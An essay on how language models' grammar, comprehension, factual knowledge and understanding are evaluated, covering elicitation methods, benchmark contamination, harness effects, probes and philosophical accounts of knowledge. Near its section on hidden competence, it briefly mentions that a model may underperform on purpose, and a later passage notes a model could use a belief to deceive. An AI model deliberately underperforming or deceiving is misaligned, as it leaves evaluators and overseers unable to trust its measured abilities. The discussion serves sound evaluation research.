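Asking a model to judge a sentence adds another demand. To test whether a model knows that a plural subject takes a plural verb, a researcher can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. She can instead quote the words and ask which word is most likely to come next, but then the model must also interpret a question about language and report on its own predictions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in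 large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on six models. Reading the probabilities generally gave equal or better results, and the two methods agreed less as the question became less like plain word prediction.

A model's tendency to say yes could make its score depend heavily on the test method. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) found this bias in models' judgements. A model tested on twenty pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical member, would score 50 per cent if it answered yes every time it was asked whether a sentence was good English. The same model could score 100 per cent on a test that compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences, if it gave the grammatical one the higher probability in every pair.

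Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities could represent its competence, and its answers to questions its performance. That is reasonable for grammar, but a customer who asks a chatbot to correct her letter gets only the performance. Researchers also often cannot compare the two, because they cannot read the probabilities. Two days before the paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users read arbitrary probabilities from one of its few models that still allowed it.

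Poor elicitation and a bad answer key can also lower a score, and the two are hard to tell apart. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) begins with a list of odd sentences that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 mostly misjudged. It counts "Dogs dogs dog dogs" as grammatical, on the reading that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. But that reading needs "dog" as a verb twice, and the sentence as printed has it only once, so the models may have lost a mark for a correct answer.

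Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, asked 120 people to rate seven sentences of these types. On six of them, the average rating disagreed with the linguists' answer. People tended to accept "More people have been to Russia than I have", which linguists reject, and to reject sentences with several nested clauses, which linguists accept. One of the six is borderline: its average was 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 7 in an earlier version of the study, and it counts as a disagreement only because the cut-off was 3.5 rather than the midpoint, 4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also struggled to give the linguists' answers until the researchers prompted it to respond as an expert in generative syntax, the school those answers come from. It then agreed with five of the seven. A low score on the original key could mean that a model judged sentences as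 most people do, or that nobody had told it whose standard to use.

### A dispute over forty questions

In their main experiment, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Dentella and colleagues asked models plain questions about short texts, because critics had objected to asking models for judgements about language. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The correct answer was yes for half of the forty questions and no for the other half. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard and Gemini, answered each question three times at any length and three times when told to use one word. Four hundred people answered twenty questions each, also three times, with the text and the question on the screen together.

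As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best, with 83 per cent correct, Llama 2 and Falcon each got 66 per cent, and Bard did worse than guessing. People got about 90 per cent, and 51 of them made no mistakes. The models also contradicted themselves, and even Falcon, the most consistent, gave the same answer all three times on only 83 per cent of questions. Dentella and colleagues concluded that models lack a real understanding of language, perhaps because they have no mechanism for building the meaning of a sentence from its parts.

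Rakshit and colleagues replied that the experiment overrated people and underrated models. They gave the questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the text and question together, as before. The other half read the text first and could not reread it once the question appeared. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, gives the exact figures for the models' one-word answers.

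| Who answered, and how | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, original study | about 90% |
| People, text and question together | 85.2% |
| People, no rereading | 73.0% |
| GPT-4, one-word answers | 81% |
| Falcon, one-word answers | 76% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |
| Llama 2, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" | 100% |

GPT-4 and Falcon beat people only when people could not reread. Rakshit and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that listeners can't replay what they hear, and that readers go back mainly when they have failed to understand. They concede that the models had the whole text available throughout. By Firestone's standard that is a serious problem, because people had to rely on memory and the models did not. When people could reread, they still outperformed every model in the original study, though their lead over GPT-4 shrank to about four points.

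Rakshit and colleagues' explanation for the drop from 90 to 85.2 per cent is weak. They attribute it to two very easy attention-check questions, which they say the original study counted towards accuracy, but Dentella and colleagues state that they left these questions out of their analysis. Counting them would have raised 85.2 to only 85.9 per cent, because they made up just 5 per cent of the questions. The original participants saw each question three times, which may have helped them.

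The reanalysis makes a stronger case about the kinds of mistakes people and models made. Two-fifths of the questions concern kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. If Steve hugged Molly and Molly kissed Donna, the official answer to whether anyone kissed Molly is no, but it is natural to suppose that Donna kissed her back. People made more mistakes on these questions than on the others in all three sets of human data, and so did Bard and Gemini, the two weakest models. Dentella and colleagues had described the models' errors as distinctly non-human, but people make at least this group of errors too.

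Rakshit and colleagues also had 350 people re-mark the 840 answers of unrestricted length, and overturned an original mark only if at least 80 per cent of an answer's judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 answers from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, raising the models' overall score by 16 percentage points. Some of the original marks were clear mistakes. For example, Falcon was marked wrong on a question whose official answer was yes, although it had answered "yes" and given the correct reason. But on about 38 per cent of answers, the new judges did not reach 80 per cent agreement either way. The judges also came from the same online pool as the people who got up to 27 per cent of the questions wrong, and someone who thinks that Donna kissed Molly back will accept a model's answer that says so. The re-marking therefore measures what ordinary readers find acceptable, which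 can differ from what is correct.

The original finding still holds as a comparison between 2023's models and people who could see the text, but the inference that the models had no means of combining meanings fails. Llama 2 got 66 per cent when it had to answer, yet it gave the right answer the higher probability on every question. A preference for "yes" can't explain this, because it would have favoured the wrong answer on half the questions. o1-mini and GPT-5, which work through a problem before answering, got perfect scores, which is also evidence against any limit in principle. GPT-5's score is less certain evidence, because the model came out nine months after the study was published and may have been trained on the questions. Rakshit and colleagues rewrote the grammar sentences to avoid that problem but kept the original puzzles.

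### Scores that are too high

Training on test items is the most obvious way to inflate a score, and outsiders can seldom rule it out. Benchmarks are public, developers collect training text from the whole web, and few disclose what they collected. The science journalist Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged parts of two well-known benchmarks were in GPT-4's training data.

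A model can also reach right answers by a shortcut, without having seen the questions before. The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to test common sense. In one item, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" removed; in a second version, he has to get "it" repaired. The model must say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. But people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a model can answer the second version from word associations alone. Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they made no sense and gave them to RoBERTa, a model that had scored over 80 per cent on the originals in some tests. RoBERTa still scored at least 60 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

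Another check is to reword a question without changing its meaning. Ananya describes an experiment by Arakelyan and colleagues with six models that had done well at judging whether one sentence implies another. When the researchers paraphrased the second sentence, the models changed up to 58 per cent of their decisions. Luck can hardly explain such a large figure, although some change was to be expected because the researchers kept only the items that a model had first got right, which would have included lucky guesses.

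Researchers can also keep the procedure and change a familiar rule. In base 10, the ordinary system, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, it is 100. GPT-4 did better than chance in base 9 but far worse than in base 10, which suggests that it relied partly on familiar sums. Most people would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9, so a fair comparison would need their scores too.

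Tuning to a benchmark raises a model's score even if no test questions have leaked and the test has no shortcuts. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, each of which would get 70 per cent on an endless supply of questions, and tests them on the same 500. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about two percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 74 per cent on average. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, about four of those points come from selection alone, and its expected score on new questions is still 70 per cent.

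In 2026, OpenAI audited two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found flaws that can make scores too low or too high. Both benchmarks ask a model to repair real software and use automatic tests to check the result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

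The two faults can hide each other. The 138 problems were 27.6 per cent of the benchmark's 500, and 59.4 per cent of the 138 is about 82. If the tests for those 82 rejected every sound solution that did not match what they checked for, a programmer who solved all 500 problems on her own might score only about 84 per cent. A model that remembered the published solutions could score higher, so near the top of the scale a better score could be evidence of memory more than of skill.

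### One model, two scores

A model's score on the same questions can change with the harness used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September 2026 with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize used a harness with features OpenAI designed for managing context, the record of earlier steps that a model has available as it works.

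OpenAI concluded in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the benchmark has no room left to measure improvement. ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models' scores, and says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. These conclusions are compatible because they concern different systems. The higher score is evidence about Astra together with OpenAI's context software. If that software supplies no solutions, the score is also evidence that the Standard harness understated what Astra can do. But comparing it with other models' scores could overstate Astra's lead, since a rival might gain just as much from software built for it. Either score needs to be reported with its harness, because the two differ by 37 points.

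### Keeping hidden competence testable

These problems make it easy for either side of an argument to explain away a result it dislikes. A model's defenders can blame the test when the model fails, and its critics can suspect a shortcut when it passes. Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that people have also used Chomsky's distinction to dismiss language models altogether, by assuming that they capture only patterns of usage and not the competence behind them. If no result could count against that assumption, better scores are irrelevant. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias, "anthropofabulation", which is scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. The answer key for the seven odd sentences had this fault, since people would have failed too.

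A claim of hidden competence is credible when the people making it identify the obstacle and predict what will happen once it is removed. Hu and Frank predicted that easier test conditions would improve scores and that weaker models would gain most, and their results could have contradicted this. Results did contradict the claim that chimpanzees lack only the right vocal tract for language, which lost most of its support after Nim, a chimpanzee, was taught sign language.

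The help must not contain the answer, as it did when a prompt told a model to output 57. An evaluator can test for this by giving the same help to a system known to lack the ability. If that system's score rises equally, the gain comes from the help rather than the model's ability. A model may also underperform on purpose, and then an easier test might not raise its score.

Failed attempts can never refute the claim that some prompt would bring out an ability. But evaluators can refute a claim that includes a limit on effort, such as that a skilled team can get a model to solve a certain kind of chemistry problem within two weeks, using any prompts and a stated amount of fine-tuning. If the team fails, it has shown that this much work was not enough to find the ability, though the model may still have it. Another team can repeat the attempt.

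## What it means for a model to know a fact

When a model answers a question wrongly, its defenders may say that it knew the right answer but failed to produce it. To test that claim, an evaluator must first decide what counts as knowing a fact. Philosophers have traditionally started from the view that knowledge is justified true belief. On this view, Ana knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it is true, she believes it, and she has a good reason to believe it, such as having read it in an atlas. The last condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses.

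In 1963, the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can still be true by luck. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for, and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but most philosophers deny that he knew it. A model that writes out its reasoning could be in a similar position if it invented a false claim and happened to reach the right answer from it.

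It is unclear what would count as a belief in a model. It could be a tendency to assert a statement whenever it is relevant, a high probability that the model assigns to the statement, or an internal state that marks the statement as true and affects what the model writes. Justification is even harder to define. An evaluator can ask the model for its reasons, but a model can give a plausible reason that had no influence on its answer. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, an evaluator could measure justification by how often the model correctly answers questions of the same kind, but she would have to specify the kind. For example, a model may be right about nearly every capital city and wrong about most small towns, and a question about Canberra could be grouped with questions about capitals or with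 questions about cities that people often get wrong.

### Competing definitions

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapts five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. One equates knowledge with true belief, where believing something includes accepting what follows from it. Another adds justification. A third, from Timothy Williamson, treats knowing as a basic state that cannot be broken down into belief plus other conditions, so an evaluator would have to find that state in the model. A fourth, from Linda Zagzebski, requires the belief to come from intellectual virtue, such as a concern for the truth. The last counts a belief as knowledge if it helps the believer make correct predictions.

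Whether a model knows a fact can depend on which of these definitions one applies, as in an example about the platypus and Meta's Llama 3. A model that predicts well could easily meet the predictive definition, but it is unclear what a concern for the truth would be in a program that predicts text. Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about a hundred professional philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they preferred and whether they thought language models can know things. An evaluator can learn from such a survey how specialists use the word, but she still has to choose a definition that suits her purpose. Someone checking a medical chatbot, for example, may need more than correct predictions.

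### One fact and four tests

To decide whether a model knows a fact, an evaluator can require a single correct answer, the same answer when she rewords the question, consistency with what the fact implies, or confidence that matches how often the model is right. Suppose she applies all four tests to a model, using the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. She runs the model with and without "thinking", the intermediate text it can write before it answers.

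| Test | Question | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | Pass | Pass |
| Paraphrase | Which venue hosted Oasis's live debut? | Pass | Pass |
| Implication | Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk? | Fail | Pass |
| Calibration | How sure are you of your answer? | Fail | Fail |

An evaluator who uses only the first two tests will conclude that the model knows the fact. If she adds the third, her conclusion depends on whether she allowed the model to think. If she requires all four, she will conclude that the model does not know the fact, whether or not she allowed it to think.

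A single answer is the weakest test because models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set a higher standard. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked thirteen models four questions about each fact, asking each question eight times. Two of the questions were worded differently but had the same answer, and the other two reversed the fact, as the Boardwalk question does. They count a model as knowing a fact only if it gets more than half of its gradable answers right on each of the four questions.

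Rewording made no significant difference in any of the 104 statistical comparisons, so for short factual questions the paraphrase test may add little to asking one question several times. But the comparisons used overall scores, so they would not detect a model that knew some facts only in one wording and about as many others only in the other.

Testing implications requires more judgement. Every fact has countless implications, and people often miss some of them, so the evaluator has to pick ones that nobody who knew the fact would miss, such as that Oasis have played in Manchester. If the model denies one of these, she also has to check that it knows the other facts involved, because it could be right that Oasis played at the Boardwalk without knowing which city the Boardwalk is in.

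Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that about 95 per cent of the answers a model gives with 95 per cent confidence are correct. Calibration is therefore a property of many answers taken together. The imaginary model was poorly calibrated because it gave its answer about the Boardwalk with 95 per cent confidence, but only 140 of the 200 answers it gave with that confidence (70 per cent) were correct.

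Calibration doesn't guarantee knowledge either. A model that reported 40 per cent confidence in every answer, and got 40 per cent of them right, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes it as a payment for a forecast. Someone who reports confidence *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. A person who is 70 per cent sure can expect 79 cents if she reports 0.7, but only about 73 cents if she reports 0.95, so she does best by being honest. A model can't collect the money, so the payment gives it no reason to be honest, but an evaluator can still use the formula to grade its reports. The model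 that always reports 40 per cent would average 0.76, compared with 1 for a model that reported full confidence in its right answers and none in its wrong ones.

### The reversal curse

The reverse of a fact seems like its easiest implication to test. If Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented such facts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on thirty paraphrases of each. When the training sentences put the description before the name, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, GPT-3 could never do this, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

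GPT-3's failure came from what it had learned in training rather than an inability to reason, since models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt. The problem also appeared to affect real facts. GPT-4 named a parent for 79 per cent of the celebrities it was asked about, such as Mary Lee Pfeiffer for Tom Cruise. Berglund and colleagues then gave it the parent from each pair it had produced and asked for the celebrity. It succeeded on only 33 per cent, even though one correct answer in ten tries was enough. GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

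Some statements can't be reversed just by swapping their terms. Dogs are mammals, for example, but it doesn't follow that all mammals are dogs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by a suitable inverse relation, so that "is the mother of" becomes "is a child of". People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction, and most can name the letter after Q faster than the letter before it. But an adult who has just learned who composed a piece can normally name the composer when given the piece and the piece when given the composer, which is why GPT-3's near-total failure on reversed questions was surprising.

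Newer models do much better on reversed questions, but a gap remains. Calderon and colleagues found that, among facts GPT-5 had stored, it recalled 82.9 per cent when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. The gap fell from nine points to two when the model could think before answering.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues showed it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appeared, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed on 95 to 98 per cent of facts. When they answered without thinking, however, these models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts under the stricter four-question standard. The researchers conclude that most errors of the best models come from failures of recall and not from missing information.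 The evidence is strongest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of facts from the least visited pages, nearly as many as from the most visited, but directly recalled only 63.3 per cent of those it had stored, against 84.6 per cent for the popular ones. Completing a passage is a lenient test of storage, though, because a model may have kept the wording without understanding what it means.

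Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. They infer that the models have learned the association in both directions, but a model needs only the forward direction to answer such a question. If the list contains "Oasis", the model can start from the band, recall that it first played at the Boardwalk, and match this with the question.

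Thinking may help in the same way, by bringing up candidates that the model can check. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that models thinking about simple factual questions rarely work through logical steps and more often list possible answers or related facts. In one experiment, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Even this raised its accuracy on one set of questions from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent, so part of the benefit comes from extra computation. Most of the rest seems to come from the related facts, since giving the model a short list of them with thinking turned off recovered most of the gain from thinking. But when the model invented facts while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

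Researchers can also change the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both usual and reversed order, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, instead studied training that hides parts of a sentence and has the model restore them. Two versions of this training gave 86.4 and 45 per cent accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities, while ordinary training stayed near zero. Accuracy fell to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

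They then examined the models' internal activity to see whether the successful ones had stored one fact that they could use in both directions. The representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a probe could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. This suggests that the models had stored two separate entries, although the probe would have missed a more complicated connection. If so, the models passed the implication test by learning the implication as an additional fact. That is enough for a user who wants an answer, but it is not good evidence that the models would draw other implications for which they had no such training.

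### Facts a model encodes but does not say

All four tests rely on a model's output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) propose a definition that can also use the model's internal activity. They collect many possible answers to a question, score each one, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The degree of knowledge, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A full measurement would average *K* over all paraphrases of the question, but this required too many resources, so they used only one wording.

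The result depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses the probabilities of the model's outputs, such as how likely it is to generate the answer or how likely it is to say "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher *K* than any external one.

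Their example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave the possible answers these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
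| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's probabilities of generating the answers rank only three pairs correctly, because "BMW" is more probable than both correct answers, and "Volvo Buses", which is correct, is less probable than every wrong one. The probe ranks all eight correctly, so by that measure the model knows the fact perfectly, although it would usually say "BMW".

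The same numbers fail the calibration test. Gemma gave a 98 per cent probability of "True" to both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", which can't both be the manufacturer. The probe's scores are also meant to be probabilities that an answer is correct, but the probe gave the correct answer, "Volvo", only 8 per cent. A model can rank answers well and still have little confidence in any of them. *K* therefore measures whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is only part of what people usually mean by knowing.

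Gekhman and colleagues applied the method to about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters and generated a thousand answers to each question from each model. On average, *K* was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score, but the difference ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. On 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in a thousand attempts.

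The probe probably detects whether an answer is correct, rather than how typical it is of the model. The correct answers in its training data were ones the model gave readily, so a probe that only recognised typical answers would have ranked an answer the model never gives near the bottom. It is less certain that the knowledge is hidden, because the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score and the study tried only three. A better prompt might have brought out some of the same answers, as thinking does in newer models.

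### When an internal state counts as a belief

A probe can separate true sentences from false ones without finding anything that works like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, and a state can meet each of them to some degree. *Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right about settled matters on which the model should have true beliefs. *Coherence* means that the state assigns the same truth value to sentences with the same meaning, and opposite truth values to a sentence and its negation. *Uniformity* means that a researcher can read the state in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* means that the model produces its output by drawing on the state as one draws on a belief.

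Probe accuracy alone has misled researchers. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were over 80 per cent accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences, as many other properties would, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence alone is similarly weak evidence, since what most Westerners believe could also form a coherent set.

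To test whether a model uses a state, researchers can alter the state and see how the model's behavior changes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state. The test is harder for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a noun from singular to plural should change "is" to "are", but a model might use a true belief to inform someone or to deceive them, so researchers need to know more about what the model is doing before they can predict the change.

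Critics object to looking for beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a plain language model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in *Critical AI*, presents a related view that false statements are a by-product of how these systems work rather than accidental glitches.

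Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan's argument confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but they track the truth about many things because this helps them survive. A model could track the truth because this helps it predict text. The reply defeats the claim that a text predictor cannot have beliefs, but it is not evidence that any model has them, and they say they are open to finding none. Frequent errors do not show that a model lacks beliefs, because a false belief is still a belief. Budding (2025) avoids some of the dispute in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* by arguing that models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, this requires one internal state to be the common cause of all the responses that a single piece of knowledge would explain. A model that stored a fact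 and its reverse as two separate entries would not meet that requirement for the fact as a whole.

The facts that Gemma and the other small models encoded but never output are hard to count as knowledge if knowledge requires belief. A probe found the right answer, so the information was in the model. But the model did not use it to answer the question, even in a thousand attempts, and the study did not test whether the model used it elsewhere. Until someone alters that information and finds that the model's behaviour changes, the use condition gives no reason to call it a belief.

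## What understanding is taken to consist in

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) distinguishes understanding from knowledge. Someone can know many facts about an engine without connecting them, but to understand the engine she has to grasp how its parts depend on one another. In an example similar to the paper's, a driver knows that she should pull over when the temperature gauge goes into the red. A mechanic also knows that the radiator cools the fluid that circulates to keep the engine from overheating, and that a faulty thermostat can block the circulation, so he can work out which repair will help.

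The philosopher James Woodward explains the metaphor of "grasp" as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The mechanic can say what would happen if the thermostat stuck, but the driver can't. Understanding comes in degrees because a person may be able to answer only some of the many such questions about an engine. An apprentice understands the engine better than the driver but less well than the mechanic.

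Knowledge has to be true, but philosophers disagree about whether understanding does. Physicists explain motion with frictionless planes, which do not exist, and some philosophers conclude that a false description can provide understanding. Others reply that the false parts of such a description do not contribute to the understanding.

### The relation between S and T

Chen and colleagues recommend putting claims about understanding in the form "S understands T". Evaluators who use this form have to specify T, the thing understood, as carefully as S, the system. A model might understand English syntax but not the meanings of English words, and understanding a programming language may differ in kind from understanding a person.

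Two evaluators who agree on S and T can still mean different things by "understands". On a model-based account, a system understands T if it has the right internal representation of T, or some other suitable internal property. On an ability-based account, it understands T if it can do the right things, such as answer questions about T or solve problems that involve it. Someone who holds either account can add a requirement about the system's causal history or subjective experience, and some philosophers combine models and abilities in a single account. Chen and colleagues advise an evaluator to choose one of these options openly and check that her evidence is the kind that option requires, but they do not argue for any of them.

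### Models and abilities

Model-based accounts are attractive because people can do equally well for different reasons. Two students may get the same mark in a geometry exam, one because she can derive the theorems and the other because she memorised the answers to last year's paper. Most teachers would say only the first understands geometry, and that she already understood it before any new question revealed the difference.

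To find this difference, AI researchers often look for a "world model", an internal representation that has the same structure as some part of the world and affects what the system does. A world model of an epidemic, for example, would represent who is in contact with whom. Researchers have found evidence of a world model in a system trained on the board game Othello. Another system, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well but seemed to represent streets that could not exist. This view also makes depth of understanding easy to explain. Newton's laws provide a deeper understanding of the planets than Kepler's because one can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's, which are more basic.

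It is much harder to say which internal properties amount to understanding, and methods for detecting them are often unreliable. A system can also have a representation that it doesn't use. If neuroscientists found that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but he regularly misapplied it, few people would say that he understood the law. The same doubt applies to the small language models that encoded correct answers but never gave them, even in a thousand attempts.

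Ability-based accounts avoid this problem, because a student who keeps misapplying a law lacks the relevant ability. A well-known source of these accounts is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. On this view, a child understands "bottle" when she can use the word appropriately in different contexts, whatever is in her head. Ability-based accounts also fit the way people test each other. Examiners test candidates without inspecting their brains, and patients care whether a doctor can diagnose them. Philosophers disagree about which abilities matter most. Their proposals include making predictions, solving problems, recognising examples, judging rival explanations and answering Woodward's questions about what would have been different.

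The main difficulty is inferring an ability from a finite set of results. An evaluator who sees a system correctly predict how far objects fall in a vacuum could credit it with understanding falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum. Further tests can help her choose, but she can never test every case. Researchers therefore often examine the system's internal workings, which can give them a reason to expect success in untested cases. Someone who holds an ability-based account can accept this as evidence of the ability and still hold that understanding consists in the ability itself.

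### History and experience

Some philosophers think a representation can be about something only if it has the right causal history. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "class 949", and the people who prepared its training data used that label for pictures of strawberries. According to these philosophers, that history is part of what makes the category one of strawberries rather than, say, wax fruit that looks the same. They explain names in a similar way. A person who says "Napoleon" refers to the French emperor because she learned the name from people who learned it from others, in a chain that goes back to him.

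Chen and colleagues describe a case where history seems to matter by itself. An AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. It has never met Alex B., a woman so similar to Alex that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. If the system understands Alex but not Alex B., only its history can explain why, because its internal model and abilities would serve either woman equally well.

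The example is less persuasive if the system helps Alex B. in her first session as well as it has ever helped Alex. She could reasonably say that it already understood her. History may determine whom or what a system's understanding is about without affecting how good that understanding is.

Those who require a history also disagree about which kind is enough. Some argue that language models are connected to strawberries through the people who wrote their training text. Critics say the history must include perception and movement, or an intention to communicate. The octopus argument about word meaning is part of this dispute. Requiring a history can also conflict with judging models by their scores. Developers can improve a model by training it on text that other models wrote, but this text has a weaker connection to the world, so an evaluator might have to say that the model's understanding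 got worse as its performance improved.

The idea that understanding T requires experience is most plausible when T is a feeling or a person. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not had the experience that goes with the word, not that she would misuse it. Someone who has never grieved may find it hard to understand a friend who is grieving. Experience may even deepen an understanding of physical facts. A person can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still understand this better after seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

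Evaluators cannot check whether a machine meets the requirement of subjective experience, because there is no widely accepted theory of experience or way to measure it. The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide, since people often have it when they are wrong. And experience might be only a cause of understanding, not part of it. On this view, a person may have to fall in love to form an accurate internal model of love, but her understanding consists in the model, so a machine that acquired the same model in another way would also understand love.

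### Verdicts on LOOK-UP and EQUATION

The accounts lead to different conclusions about LOOK-UP, the table of stored distances, and EQUATION, the Newtonian formula that scored lower on the same assessment.

| What understanding requires | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|
| The right internal model | Fails, because it has no representation of how distance depends on time | Passes, because its formula represents that dependence |
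| Success on this assessment | Does better, with 83% | Does worse, with 76% |
| Success on new cases as well | Fails at any time missing from the table | Passes |
| The right history, in addition | Passes for the kinds of fall in the table, if the entries are real measurements | Depends on where the formula came from |
| The right experience, in addition | Fails, if it has no experience | Fails, if it has no experience |

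Under an ability-based account, adding a few questions can change which system is judged to understand better. Suppose LOOK-UP leads EQUATION by 83 to 76 on a 100-question assessment, and an evaluator adds ten questions about times missing from the table. If LOOK-UP fails all ten and EQUATION gets eight right, EQUATION leads by 84 to 83. Evaluators who hold an ability-based account therefore have good reason to include new cases, which can let them prefer EQUATION without looking inside either system.

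But EQUATION's understanding is narrow. Its only input is a time, so for a stone that falls for two seconds on the Moon, it would return the distance for the Earth, about 19.6 metres instead of 3.2. By Woodward's standard, it understands how distance depends on time but not how distance depends on gravity, even though *g* appears in its formula. It also ignores air resistance. A careful evaluator would say it understands how distance depends on time for objects falling near the Earth's surface when air resistance is negligible.

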